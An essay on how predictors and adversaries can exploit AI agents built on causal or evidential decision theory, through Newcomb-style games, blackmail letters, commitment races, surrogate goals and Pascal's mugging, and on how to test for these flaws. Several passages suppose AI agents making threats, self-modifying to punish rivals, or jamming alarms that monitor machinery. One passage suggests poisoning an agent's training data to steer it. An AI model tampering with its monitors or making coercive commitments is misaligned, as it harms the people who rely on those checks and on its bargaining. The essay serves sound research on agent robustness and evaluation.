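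Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair, arguing that any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. They add that the objection "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain why a theory that fails elsewhere does well in one case, but begs the question when the dispute is about whether the choice is rational.

The philosophical standoff may well be real, but that doesn't help a designer who wanted the million and could have built an agent that got it. The causal reply also depends on the fact that the CDT agent in Newcomb's problem never had a chance at the million. The reply would be harder to make if the agent could have kept everything it had by walking away, but handed some of it over anyway.

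### The seller's game

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which an agent loses money on average to someone who can predict its choices. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both sides know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

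If the buyer takes a box, there is a 25% chance that it holds $3. The buyer pays $1 and gets back an average of $0.75, for an average loss of $0.25, while declining costs nothing. EDT and FDT both decline.

CDT treats the contents as settled, so it uses the probabilities that the buyer had before considering which box to take. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2, and p₀ its probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted box 1, and the same goes for box 2, so

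P(money in box 1) + P(money in box 2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀.

The buyer's probabilities that each box holds $3 add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or higher. The buyer values that box at $1.50 or more and expects to gain at least $0.50 after paying the $1 price. Once it has paid, however, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. Over 1,000 such purchases, the buyer would expect to gain at least $500 but would lose about $250.

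With a prize of $3, the seller makes a profit if she is right more than two times in three. A smaller prize lets her profit with lower accuracy. Suppose she is right only 55% of the time and puts in $2.10. CDT still recommends buying, since half of $2.10 is more than the $1 price, and she makes 5.5 cents per sale on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that there is a profitable prize for any accuracy above 50%. As evidence that people are about that predictable, they mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over some 2.2 million rounds.

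The seller's only special knowledge is which choice the buyer is likely to make. If the buyer is a deterministic program and she has its code, she can find this out by running it. The buyer also has to know the rules. If the seller hid them, any agent might buy out of ignorance, and the loss would not be evidence of a flawed decision procedure.

Most tests leave this game out because test writers fix the right answers before they know which agent will take the test. In this game, the contents of the boxes depend on a forecast of one particular agent. An evaluator who thought of the game could build it easily by running the agent a few hundred times, noting which box it prefers, and filling the other one.

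### Can a causal agent decline, or toss a coin?

Declining is one of the buyer's options, and CDT values it correctly at zero. The agent doesn't choose it because a box looks better.

However, the buyer will pay to avoid the offer. In an extended version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she proposes to cancel the offer for $0.20. The buyer can't bind itself on Monday to refuse on Tuesday, so it forecasts its own purchase as it would any other event. It expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. This loss is certain, though the buyer could have kept all its money by declining both the cancellation and the boxes.

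Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the prediction dates from Sunday, so the agent can't affect it on either Monday or Tuesday. This differs from Newcomb's problem, where a causal theorist might say that an agent can reasonably take different views before and after the prediction, because a commitment to one-boxing can affect it only beforehand. An agent that chose a plan on Monday and stuck to it would avoid the $0.20 fee but would still buy a box. Policy selection solves the whole problem only if the agent judges its plan as though it had adopted it before the prediction.

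The buyer could also choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. It would then have a 50% chance of finding the money and would gain $0.50 on average. The coin is therefore worth $0.75 to a buyer who would otherwise lose $0.25 on average. But a CDT buyer won't pay for it, because it already expects to gain at least $0.50 from the box it thinks is best. It may toss a coin if the boxes look equally good, but an extra cent in one of them could be enough to stop it from doing so.

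Yudkowsky and Soares describe a harsher version of this mistake. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and Death has already predicted perfectly where she will be. Surviving would be worth $1,000,000 to her. A CDT agent in her position prefers to flee if it expects to stay, and prefers to stay if it expects to flee. Under one proposal for ending this back-and-forth, it settles at a 50.05% probability of staying. Somebody then offers to sell it a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict, for $1. Using the coin would raise its chance of survival from zero to 50%. But because CDT treats Death's location as independent of the choice, the agent acts as though it already had that chance and turns the coin down.

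Many AI agents already choose with some randomness, because language models usually draw each word at random from a weighted list. This protects an agent in the seller's game only if it picks the boxes about equally often. If it takes the left box three times out of four, a seller who always bets on left predicts its choice with the 75% accuracy of the original example. If the seller can see that the buyer is tossing a coin, she can also punish this by emptying both boxes. A buyer who follows CDT then correctly concludes that tossing is a bad idea and goes back to picking a box.

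Other repairs change how the agent handles uncertainty. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that in similar cases CDT recommends the risky option only to risk-neutral agents, and that a risk-averse agent can choose the safe one. In the seller's game, however, a seller who predicts more accurately can overcome this caution by offering a larger prize. With 99% accuracy, she profits on average from any prize below $100. To avoid the loss, the buyer would have to refuse what looks like an even chance of gaining nearly $99 at the risk of losing $1, and an agent that cautious would be of little use in business.

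Oesterheld and Conitzer see more promise in an agent that works with a range of probabilities and judges each option by the probability least favorable to it. If the agent can't rule out, for either box, that it is probably empty, it buys neither, and it can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They still call their game a devastating counterexample to CDT in its orthodox form, and for a designer that seems right. She can see, without settling what rationality is, that the agent knew all the facts and paid for something when it could have kept its money. She could still use a modified CDT, but she would have to check that it doesn't lose as much elsewhere by refusing good offers with uncertain odds.

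### Paying for good news

EDT's characteristic weakness is that it values an action partly for what the action reveals, which Lewis criticized as "managing the news". Soares and Fallenstein describe a way to take an EDT agent's money by exploiting this weakness, and call it Evidential Blackmail.

A wealthy AI agent trades on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. She is known for her honesty, has the agent's source code, and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a letter. She sends the letter if exactly one of these is true:

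- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay her $100 million on receiving the letter
- there is a scandal, and the agent will not pay

The letter explains all this and asks for the money. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays.

The payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. It does affect when the agent gets letters, as a comparison of the two kinds of agent shows:

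| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | gets the letter, loses $100 million | gets no letter, loses $150 million |
| Agent that refuses | gets no letter, loses nothing | gets the letter, loses $150 million |

The expected losses are:

- paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- refusing: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Both agents suffer equally from scandals, but the one that pays also loses $99.6 million on average to the researcher. CDT and FDT refuse to pay because neither treats the scandal as depending on the choice.

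Yudkowsky objects in *termite dilemma* that people would not normally call this blackmail. The researcher indeed makes no threat and would not cause the scandal. She is selling the agent good news that it could have had for free. CDT is weak against real threats, which policy selection can deter.

She needs to know more than the seller with two boxes did. Besides predicting the agent, she has to learn a fact that matters to it and that it can't check, and the agent has to trust her completely. At these stakes she also needs to be extremely accurate. Suppose she predicts correctly with probability a, whatever the agent is going to do. If it gets the letter and refuses, the probability of a scandal is

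0.004a / [0.004a + 0.996 × (1 − a)].

If her accuracy *a* is 99%, this probability is only 28%, because her mistakes are still more common than scandals. The expected loss from refusing is about $43 million, so even an EDT agent keeps its $100 million. The agent would pay only if her accuracy were above roughly 99.8%.

But she can ask for less. With the same scandal and the same prior probability, the largest demand that an EDT agent would meet is roughly as follows:

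| Accuracy of the prediction | Largest demand |
|---|---|
| 60% | $0.5 million |
| 90% | $5 million |
| 99% | $43 million |
| 99.8% | $100 million |
| 100% | $150 million |

The 99.8% figure applies only to one letter that demands a large payment, and the predictor can profit from any accuracy above 50%. In XOR Blackmail, a version by Yudkowsky and Soares, the letter is about termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage, and it asks for only $1,000. If the chance of termites were 0.4%, a predictor who was right 54% of the time could collect the payment.

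Evaluators would be unlikely to send such a letter by accident. They might well test an agent on fraud and extortion, but an EDT agent could pass those tests, because a letter from an ordinary swindler isn't reliable evidence about the world. This letter works only because everything in it is true. To stage it fully, an evaluator would have to know something the agent doesn't, predict the agent's response, and send the letter in some cases but not others. If she shows the letter to every agent she tests, she breaks the rule stated in it, and an agent that realises this has no reason to pay.

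### The tickle and ratification defences

Philosophers sympathetic to EDT have long tried to stop it from managing the news. The tickle defence, due to Ellery Eells, is the reply to the smoking lesion problem that relies on the agent noticing its own craving. Once it has done so,

P(lesion | craving, smokes) = P(lesion | craving, refrains),

and it can smoke with a clear conscience. Casper notes that this can fail if the agent can't observe its own motives, or if it counts itself among agents who decide in a similar way.

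Under Richard Jeffrey's ratification defence, an agent should choose only what it would still endorse on learning that it was going to choose it. Suppose the agent assumes that it will refrain from smoking. It then thinks it probably has no lesion and, given that belief, would rather smoke, so refraining fails the test.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that both defences can lead an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent then gives up the million, and winning the million was the best argument for EDT.

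Neither helps with the researcher's letter. The tickle defence needs some inner state that, once known, makes the act uninformative. But if the researcher is never wrong, then whenever the agent receives the letter, there is no scandal if it pays and there is one if it refuses. The act therefore remains informative whatever the agent knows about its motives.

Ratification fails for the same reason. If the agent assumes that it will pay, it believes there is no scandal, but paying still looks better than refusing. When it considers refusing, it has to suppose that it refuses and that the letter is true, which means there is a scandal. The agent therefore endorses its choice to pay. If it assumes instead that it will refuse, paying looks better again, so refusal fails the ratification test.

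The defences may work somewhat better against an imperfect predictor, depending on why she makes mistakes. If she predicts only from the agent's first inclination, an agent that notices it is inclined to pay can infer that she probably sent the letter because of that inclination and that there is no scandal. It can then refuse to pay. This won't work against a predictor who runs the agent's whole program, because her forecast already takes into account that the agent will reconsider.

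Khan reports in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) that critics have argued that tickles and ratification failed to reconcile EDT with CDT, but that Huttegger has since developed a theory of deliberation that reconciles their recommendations. Such a reconciliation would also have a drawback for a designer, because to the extent that a repaired EDT agrees with CDT, she should expect it to lose where CDT loses, for instance by defecting against its copies.

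### Managing the news without an outside predictor

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a case in which EDT is unsafe even if nobody else can both predict the agent and learn its secrets, because the agent only has to predict itself.

John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds, and he forgets the first before the second begins. In each round, a light flashes green with 90% probability if the coin landed heads, and red with 90% probability if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round will show red too. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

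If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, the red light is weaker evidence, because this may be the second round and the light may be red only because he rigged it. In a version where the lights differ in brightness, so that no two rounds look the same, the chance of torture if he pays is about 86.7%, so EDT recommends paying. But paying doesn't affect the coin. As Isaacs and Levinstein remark, people who pay get tortured just as often as people who don't, so the question "why ain'cha rich?" counts against EDT in this case.

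The tickle defence does not apply to this case, because the evidence comes from John's choice, not from any urge that precedes it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that a ratification requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they distrust such requirements because they sometimes forbid every option, as in the seller's game. If the buyer assumes it will take one box, the other looks better. If it assumes it will decline, both boxes look full, so buying one looks better.

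An AI agent may be closer to John's position than most people are. Imagine one that monitors machinery, keeps no memory between sessions and knows that it responds to every alarm in the same way. If it jams alarms in the "on" position, the alarm it hears now may be sounding because it jammed it in an earlier session, and the machinery may be fine. EDT counts this as a reason to jam the alarm. In a test with only one session, the agent would have no past tampering to infer, so it would not have this reason.

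Someone who can't predict the agent may still be able to exploit it by controlling what it believes. Casper suggests that an adversary could use training data to convince an EDT agent that a bad choice goes along with good outcomes among agents like itself. In principle, this could make the agent do almost anything. Experience might not correct the false belief, because the agent may never try the alternative.

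Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of how such a belief can sustain itself. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1, it will regard taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit it, which would mean a net loss of $900. So it takes the $1. As long as it chooses this way, it takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it, and its records confirm the belief.

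## Committing too late or too early

An agent can also lose to a predictor by committing too late or too early. If it decides only after seeing the facts, the predictor may arrange them so that giving in is the agent's best remaining option. If it commits before it knows enough, it may end up in a fight that neither side wanted.

### Deciding once the virus is out

Soares and Fallenstein show how deciding late can hurt an agent with a case they call Counterfactual Blackmail. As in the scandal letter case, a wealthy AI agent trades on the stock market, and an honest researcher has its source code and predicts it perfectly. This time she makes a real threat. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day and then activates unless the agent has sent her $100 million. She is very averse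 to risk, so she will release it only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

Once the virus has been released, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. A CDT agent therefore pays. So does an EDT agent, because once the attack has happened, paying is also evidence of a smaller loss. The researcher foresees this and attacks. If she had foreseen a refusal, she would not have released the virus, and the agent would have lost nothing.

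An agent that uses policy selection compares whole plans without taking the attack as given:

- pay if attacked: the researcher attacks, and the agent loses $100 million
- refuse if attacked: the researcher does not attack, and the agent loses nothing

The agent adopts the plan to refuse, and would stick to it even if it saw the virus. It would never see the virus if the predictor were perfect, but a real predictor makes mistakes, and refusing after a mistake would cost $50 million more than paying. Suppose the predictor misjudges the agent with probability e, whatever the agent's plan. An agent that plans to refuse expects to lose e × $150 million, and one that plans to pay expects to lose (1 − e) × $100 million. Refusing is the better plan as long as e is below 40%.

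Other attackers may not care what the agent is likely to do. If a share s of them would release the virus regardless and the rest predict perfectly, refusing costs s × $150 million per potential attacker, while paying costs $100 million. Paying is the better plan if s is above two thirds. Policy selection therefore recommends giving in when too few attackers respond to the agent's plan.

In everyday dealings, concern for the future often hides the flaw. A CDT agent will refuse to pay if it expects other attackers to hear about its response, because losing an extra $50 million today is worthwhile if it deters even one later demand for $100 million. The flaw appears when the attack is secret or the agent expects no later attacks.

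### Two full boxes

In Counterfactual Blackmail, a good plan costs the agent nothing if the predictor is perfect, because the agent never has to carry it out. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent does have to carry out the plan, by leaving behind $1,000 that it can see. CDT and EDT agents won't do this, so a good predictor will nearly always have left box B empty for them.

EDT does well when the contents are hidden, so an EDT agent has a reason to avoid looking. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that it would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor is 99% accurate and forecasts what the agent will do blindfolded, the agent expects $990,000 with the blindfold and $11,000 without, so it would pay up to $979,000. This is odd because economists normally assume that a rational agent never expects more information to make it worse off.

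Yudkowsky and Soares concede that most people think it rational to take both boxes here. They reply that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people have the opposite intuition. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. It knows this in advance, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will most likely leave it behind.

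The table compares the results. For the boxes, policy selection means leaving A behind only if B is full.

| | CDT or EDT | Policy selection |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail, perfect predictor | pays, loses $100 million | refuses, loses nothing |
| Transparent boxes, 99% accuracy | takes both, expects $11,000 | leaves A, expects $990,010 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, 99% accuracy | does not pay, expects to lose $990,000 | pays, expects to lose $10,990 |

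Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to the way the stories are told. The box story puts a million dollars in plain view, while the hitchhiker story describes a death in the desert. They also mention that cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. I think this last difference is more than presentation, because someone who pays out of gratitude values keeping the promise, which changes the payoffs. But gratitude doesn't help a designer whose agent has no such values. A purchasing agent is in the hitchhiker's position whenever a supplier ships goods before payment and the bill is too small to sue over. If the agent decides whether to pay only after delivery, it will keep the money, and a supplier who has tried out the same model will not ship.

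### Why each side wants to commit first

An agent that settles its plan in advance in effect makes many commitments at once, and agents that see the advantage of this may do it too soon. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents can end up racing to bind themselves as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results.

Kokotajlo describes agents that judge an action entirely by its expected consequences and ignore how the present situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two such agents meet, the one that has already committed to a course of action can largely dictate what the other does. For example, in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and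 the one who swerves loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

Suppose two AI agents have to divide 100 hours of computing time. Each can lock itself into demanding 60 hours. If neither does, they take 50 each. If one does, the other finds out and accepts 40, since the alternative is no deal. If both do, there is no deal and both get nothing. Let c be the probability, in one agent's view, that the other has locked itself in:

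- locking in: 60 × (1 − c)
- waiting: 50 × (1 − c) + 40 × c

Locking in is better if c is below 20%. If each agent puts c at 10%, each expects 54 hours from locking in and 49 from waiting, so both lock in and get nothing. If a clash also did each of them damage worth 100 hours, they would be more careful, but locking in would still look better whenever c was below about 7%.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how two AIs could make incompatible commitments because neither learns of the other's demand in time. Each AI can bind a successor to demanding 60% of a resource, but verifying what the other has done takes a while, so both may commit before either finds out.

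### When knowing more is a disadvantage

The agent that waits gets 40 hours only because it learns that the other has locked itself in. The other agent would have much less reason to commit if it knew that the waiting agent could not find this out. Kokotajlo stresses that "first" and "later" in a commitment race refer to how much an agent has learned about the other side by the time it chooses, not to clock time. An agent that decided years ago still moved second if it had worked out what its rival would demand and adapted to that. Thinking can therefore weaken an agent's position even when nobody has threatened it.

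Soares and Fallenstein give an example of this, a game that Slepnev described in 2011. A human and an AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor.

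The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever number n she writes and choose the best reply, 10 − n. She writes 9 rather than 10 because a 10 would leave the agent with nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to keep the total within the limit. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1, since any other number would earn it nothing. The agent gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

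Policy selection does not prevent this. The agent in the example uses an updateless theory that also takes logical dependence into account. But the human has not simulated the agent and is acting on its general reputation, so no plan the agent adopts now will change what she writes, and 1 is its best number against her.

The agent could do better only by changing what people expect of it. Suppose it always writes 5, and a share h of its opponents know this and write 5 too, while the rest still write 9. It then earns an average of 5h dollars, which is more than the $1 it would get from replying to 9 every time if h is above 20%. But if two stubborn players each always write 6, both will get nothing.

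### When two reasonable commitments collide

A stubborn agent can be dangerous even if it isn't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

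The computing-time example shows how these can conflict. Suppose A values every hour equally, and B has no use for more than 50 hours. The product of their gains is largest at 50 hours each. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is 100 hours for A and 50 for B. Each therefore gets two thirds of its maximum, about 67 hours for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to accepting no less than 67 hours and B no less than 50, they need 117 hours but have only 100. Each then regards the other as a bully it has committed to punishing. If they had adopted each other's principles, their minimum demands would have totalled only about 83 hours, but an agent choosing a principle early has a reason to prefer the one that favours it.

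Kokotajlo argues that even a very capable agent may fail to see this coming and make a better commitment, because the pressure to commit early discourages the thinking that would reveal the danger. Both agents would be better off if they learned more first, but each gains by committing while it still knows little. Brutal threats are fairly rare among people, but he suggests they could be more common among AIs, because an AI may be able to bind itself just by altering its code, others may find its commitment easier to believe, and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. He is not certain that the problem is large.

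Agents might escape a commitment race by refusing to predict the other side until they have committed themselves. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could do this. Its author then found what may be a fatal flaw in the argument, and the revised post claims only that the proposed solution can stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster. That would still be valuable, since demands for 117 hours when only 100 are available do little harm compared with a war.

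I think the objection from intelligence is strongest for agents that have time to reflect before they can bind themselves, and weakest for those that can commit early on. For example, when Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

### Conditional and partial commitments

An agent can make its commitment depend on what the other side has committed to. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other player has committed to the same strategy. If each player can verify the other's program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by secretly planning to defect. This approach can work for agents that reason quite differently from each other, unlike FDT's solution to the prisoner's dilemma with a twin.

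Conditions help less when the two sides want different deals. In the computing-time example, each agent could demand 60 hours but settle for 40 if it finds that the other has also demanded 60. A rival that sees this condition can safely lock in 60, and the conditional agent again gives in after its rival has committed. If it removes the condition, it again risks a collision. A condition that drops both sides to 50 would work only if both adopted it, and they may disagree about whether 50 is fair.

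Another remedy is to make only a partial commitment, leaving room for new considerations. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lets each of two AIs commit to some constraints early and settle on a complete strategy only after thinking more. For example, an AI might hand later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or promise to apply the same standards of fairness to both sides.

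A rival may exploit an agent's delay in committing. If Alice is waiting until she can commit to a better strategy, Bob may lock in high demands now in the hope of influencing her. She can try to discourage him by avoiding news of his commitments until she is ready, but Bob may do the same, and they may then make incompatible commitments. Alice needs a policy that can change in response to a good argument about fairness, but not just because Bob has committed himself. Separating the two will be hard, since Bob can present his demand as an argument, possibly a good one.

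### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't reliably avoid conflict may still be able to make it less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how they bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In an example from *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024), two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory agree to a lottery in which each has the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war.

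Suppose the territory is worth 100 to either side, A would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 30 by fighting. A then expects 60 − 30 = 30 from war, and B expects 40 − 30 = 10. If they instead hold a lottery for the territory with the same odds, A expects 60 and B expects 40. To set up the lottery, they have to agree on each side's chance of winning a war, but not on what division would be fair.

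Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, whose competitor, Alice, threatens his AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

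Oesterheld and colleagues tested this on language models in 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate one. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than fine-tuning it (training it further on examples). A three-step procedure worked about as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects. The model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a separate context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. The experiments show that developers can produce the intended response to surrogate threats. They don't show that a real opponent would trust the arrangement and switch to harmless threats.

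Alice also has no reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead if the agent treats both threats alike. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats, though this risks changing how it behaves towards someone who ignores the surrogate goal. A surrogate goal also doesn't stop an agent from giving in too readily. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the agent could learn to care about the researcher burning her own money, so that she could threaten to do that instead of crashing the market, but it would still pay her $100 million.

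Making conflict less destructive can also lead agents to demand more. With war as the alternative, A would settle for anything above 30, and B for anything above 10. Once the lottery replaces war, A wants at least 60 and B at least 40, which leaves them almost nothing to negotiate. The agents therefore have to commit to bargaining as if failure would still lead to war, and each has to believe that the other is doing so. They may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Macé and colleagues note that A might accept only a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning the war, while B insists on even odds.

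DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, prove a result that addresses part of this problem. Their agents submit programs that can read one another and renegotiate if their demands clash. Under mild conditions on the agents' beliefs, each agent prefers to be willing to renegotiate, and each gets at least as much as it would from the efficient deal it likes least. A deal is efficient if no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off. The agents don't need to coordinate on a particular improvement.

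This guarantee is weak. When two agents divide 100 hours, one efficient deal gives everything to the other side, so the guaranteed minimum is zero hours. The result rules out a war that leaves both worse off than surrender, but it allows all 100 hours to go to waste. As Macé and colleagues explain, it also assumes that the agents make perfectly credible commitments independently of one another, whereas a commitment race is largely about influencing the other side by going first. DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work the core of the argument does not seem to need the independence assumption, but that this still needs checking.

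Even a sound method may be unavailable when agents need it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) finds that deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings, though other settings have efficient algorithms. Developers could also rule the method out by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a strict rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach any humans. I would be slow to relax such a rule, since it also guards against worse things than a missed bargain. But the example shows that an ordinary safety rule can restrict how an agent bargains in ways its developers did not consider.

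### What a test would have to include

Testing one agent on its own can't reveal either fault and may reward both. Suppose an evaluator shows the agent a virus that has already been released and scores the result. Paying saves $50 million, so an agent that pays scores better. Similarly, if she always fills both transparent boxes, an agent earns $1,000 more by taking both. In each case she has fixed how often the agent faces an attack or a full box, which the agent's policy should influence.

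Premature commitment can also look like skill. Against a scripted partner that always gives in, an agent that commits to demanding 60 hours gets 60 every time, while a more patient agent gets 50. To see the failure, the evaluator would have to pair the first agent with a copy of itself, in which case both get nothing.

To measure how much an agent loses by deciding too late, the evaluator needs opponents that can study the agent before choosing whether to threaten it, and has to count the threats they decide not to make. Suppose 200 potential attackers examine two versions of an agent. All of them attack the version that pays when threatened, which loses $20 billion in total. Only ten careless ones attack the version that refuses, which loses $1.5 billion. The evaluator has to compare these totals, because the version that refuses looks worse per attack, losing $150 million rather than $100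 million.

A test for premature commitment needs at least two agents that can bind themselves, for instance because the software running the test rejects any later change of mind. The agents should be able to wait and learn more before committing, and they should hear of each other's commitments only after some delay. Some opponents should come from other developers and have different ideas about fairness, since copies of one agent may agree on a principle that outsiders reject. The test also needs many encounters. If each agent locks in its demand 20% of the time, independently of the other, both will do so in only 4% of encounters, and there is a 13% chance that this never happens in 50 encounters.

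DiGiovanni plans to build up to tests of this kind, starting with chat conversations, then negotiations between language-model agents that delegate to other agents, and then more elaborate simulated environments. The aim is to find clear mistakes, such as endorsing an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives. DiGiovanni expects that these mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well findings from current models will apply to later ones.

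## Enormous stakes at tiny probabilities, and uncertainty about where one is

To exploit the flaws described so far, someone has to predict the agent, threaten it, or know something that it wants to know. An agent that multiplies probabilities by utilities has another weakness if an outcome's utility has no upper limit. A large enough payoff then outweighs any improbability, so anyone can try to exploit the agent by naming a large number.

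### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal, who values every further happy day equally and doesn't mind risk. The mugger says that he has magic powers and will repay Pascal in extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that he will keep this promise is one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days:

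- keeping the wallet: 1 day
- handing it over: 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ = 100 days

Pascal can find no mistake in the sum and gives up his wallet.

Pascal could have avoided this by believing the promise less as it grew. Baumann (2009) points out that the mugger names the prize only after Pascal has settled on a probability that the mugger will keep his promise, whatever the prize. If Pascal had waited to hear the prize, he could have chosen a probability below one in 10¹⁸, and the offer would have been a bad one.

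A standard rule for assigning probabilities doesn't lower them fast enough to offset the growing stakes. Under the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, a hypothesis that takes K bits to write as a computer program starts with a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ. Each extra 20 bits makes it about a million times less likely. But as Yudkowsky observed when he named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a short program can describe an immense number. Suppose the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits, which gives it a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and he promises to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Specifying that number adds few bits. Multiplying it by 10⁻³⁰¹ only subtracts 301 from an exponent of 10¹⁰⁰, which leaves it practically unchanged.

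In a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky explains that the problem arises even without a mugger. There is always a slightly more complex hypothesis with a vastly larger payoff, so the sum that defines expected utility does not converge. He thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show this, because one can reasonably give a stranger's claim to such powers a probability below one in 10¹⁸.

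The mugger might do the opposite of what he promises, but this possibility offsets the promised benefit completely only if the two have exactly equal expected value. Suppose the probability that paying saves 10⁵⁰ lives is 10⁻³⁰, and the probability that it kills as many is smaller by one part in a million. Paying still saves 10¹⁴ lives in expectation. Yudkowsky expects a person to dismiss the offer, but a program that does the calculation would act on that difference.

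### The St Petersburg game

Even with ordinary coins and known odds, expected utility can be infinite. In the St Petersburg game, a player starts with $2 and tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Each head doubles the prize. The player therefore wins $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, and so on, so the expected prize is

2/2 + 4/4 + 8/8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...,

which has no limit. An agent that values every dollar equally would pay any price to play. If it paid $1,000, it would lose money in 511 games out of 512.

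In practice, nobody can pay an unlimited prize. If the other side can pay at most about $1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰ dollars), the game is worth only $41. The agent would pay more only if it gave some weight to the possibility of far larger prizes. The mugger succeeds because the agent gives weight to such possibilities.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that the agent strangely prefers the game to every prize it could win from it, because each prize is finite. Casper notes that such an agent would give up its winnings and pay a fee to play again whenever it got the chance.

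### The procrastination trap

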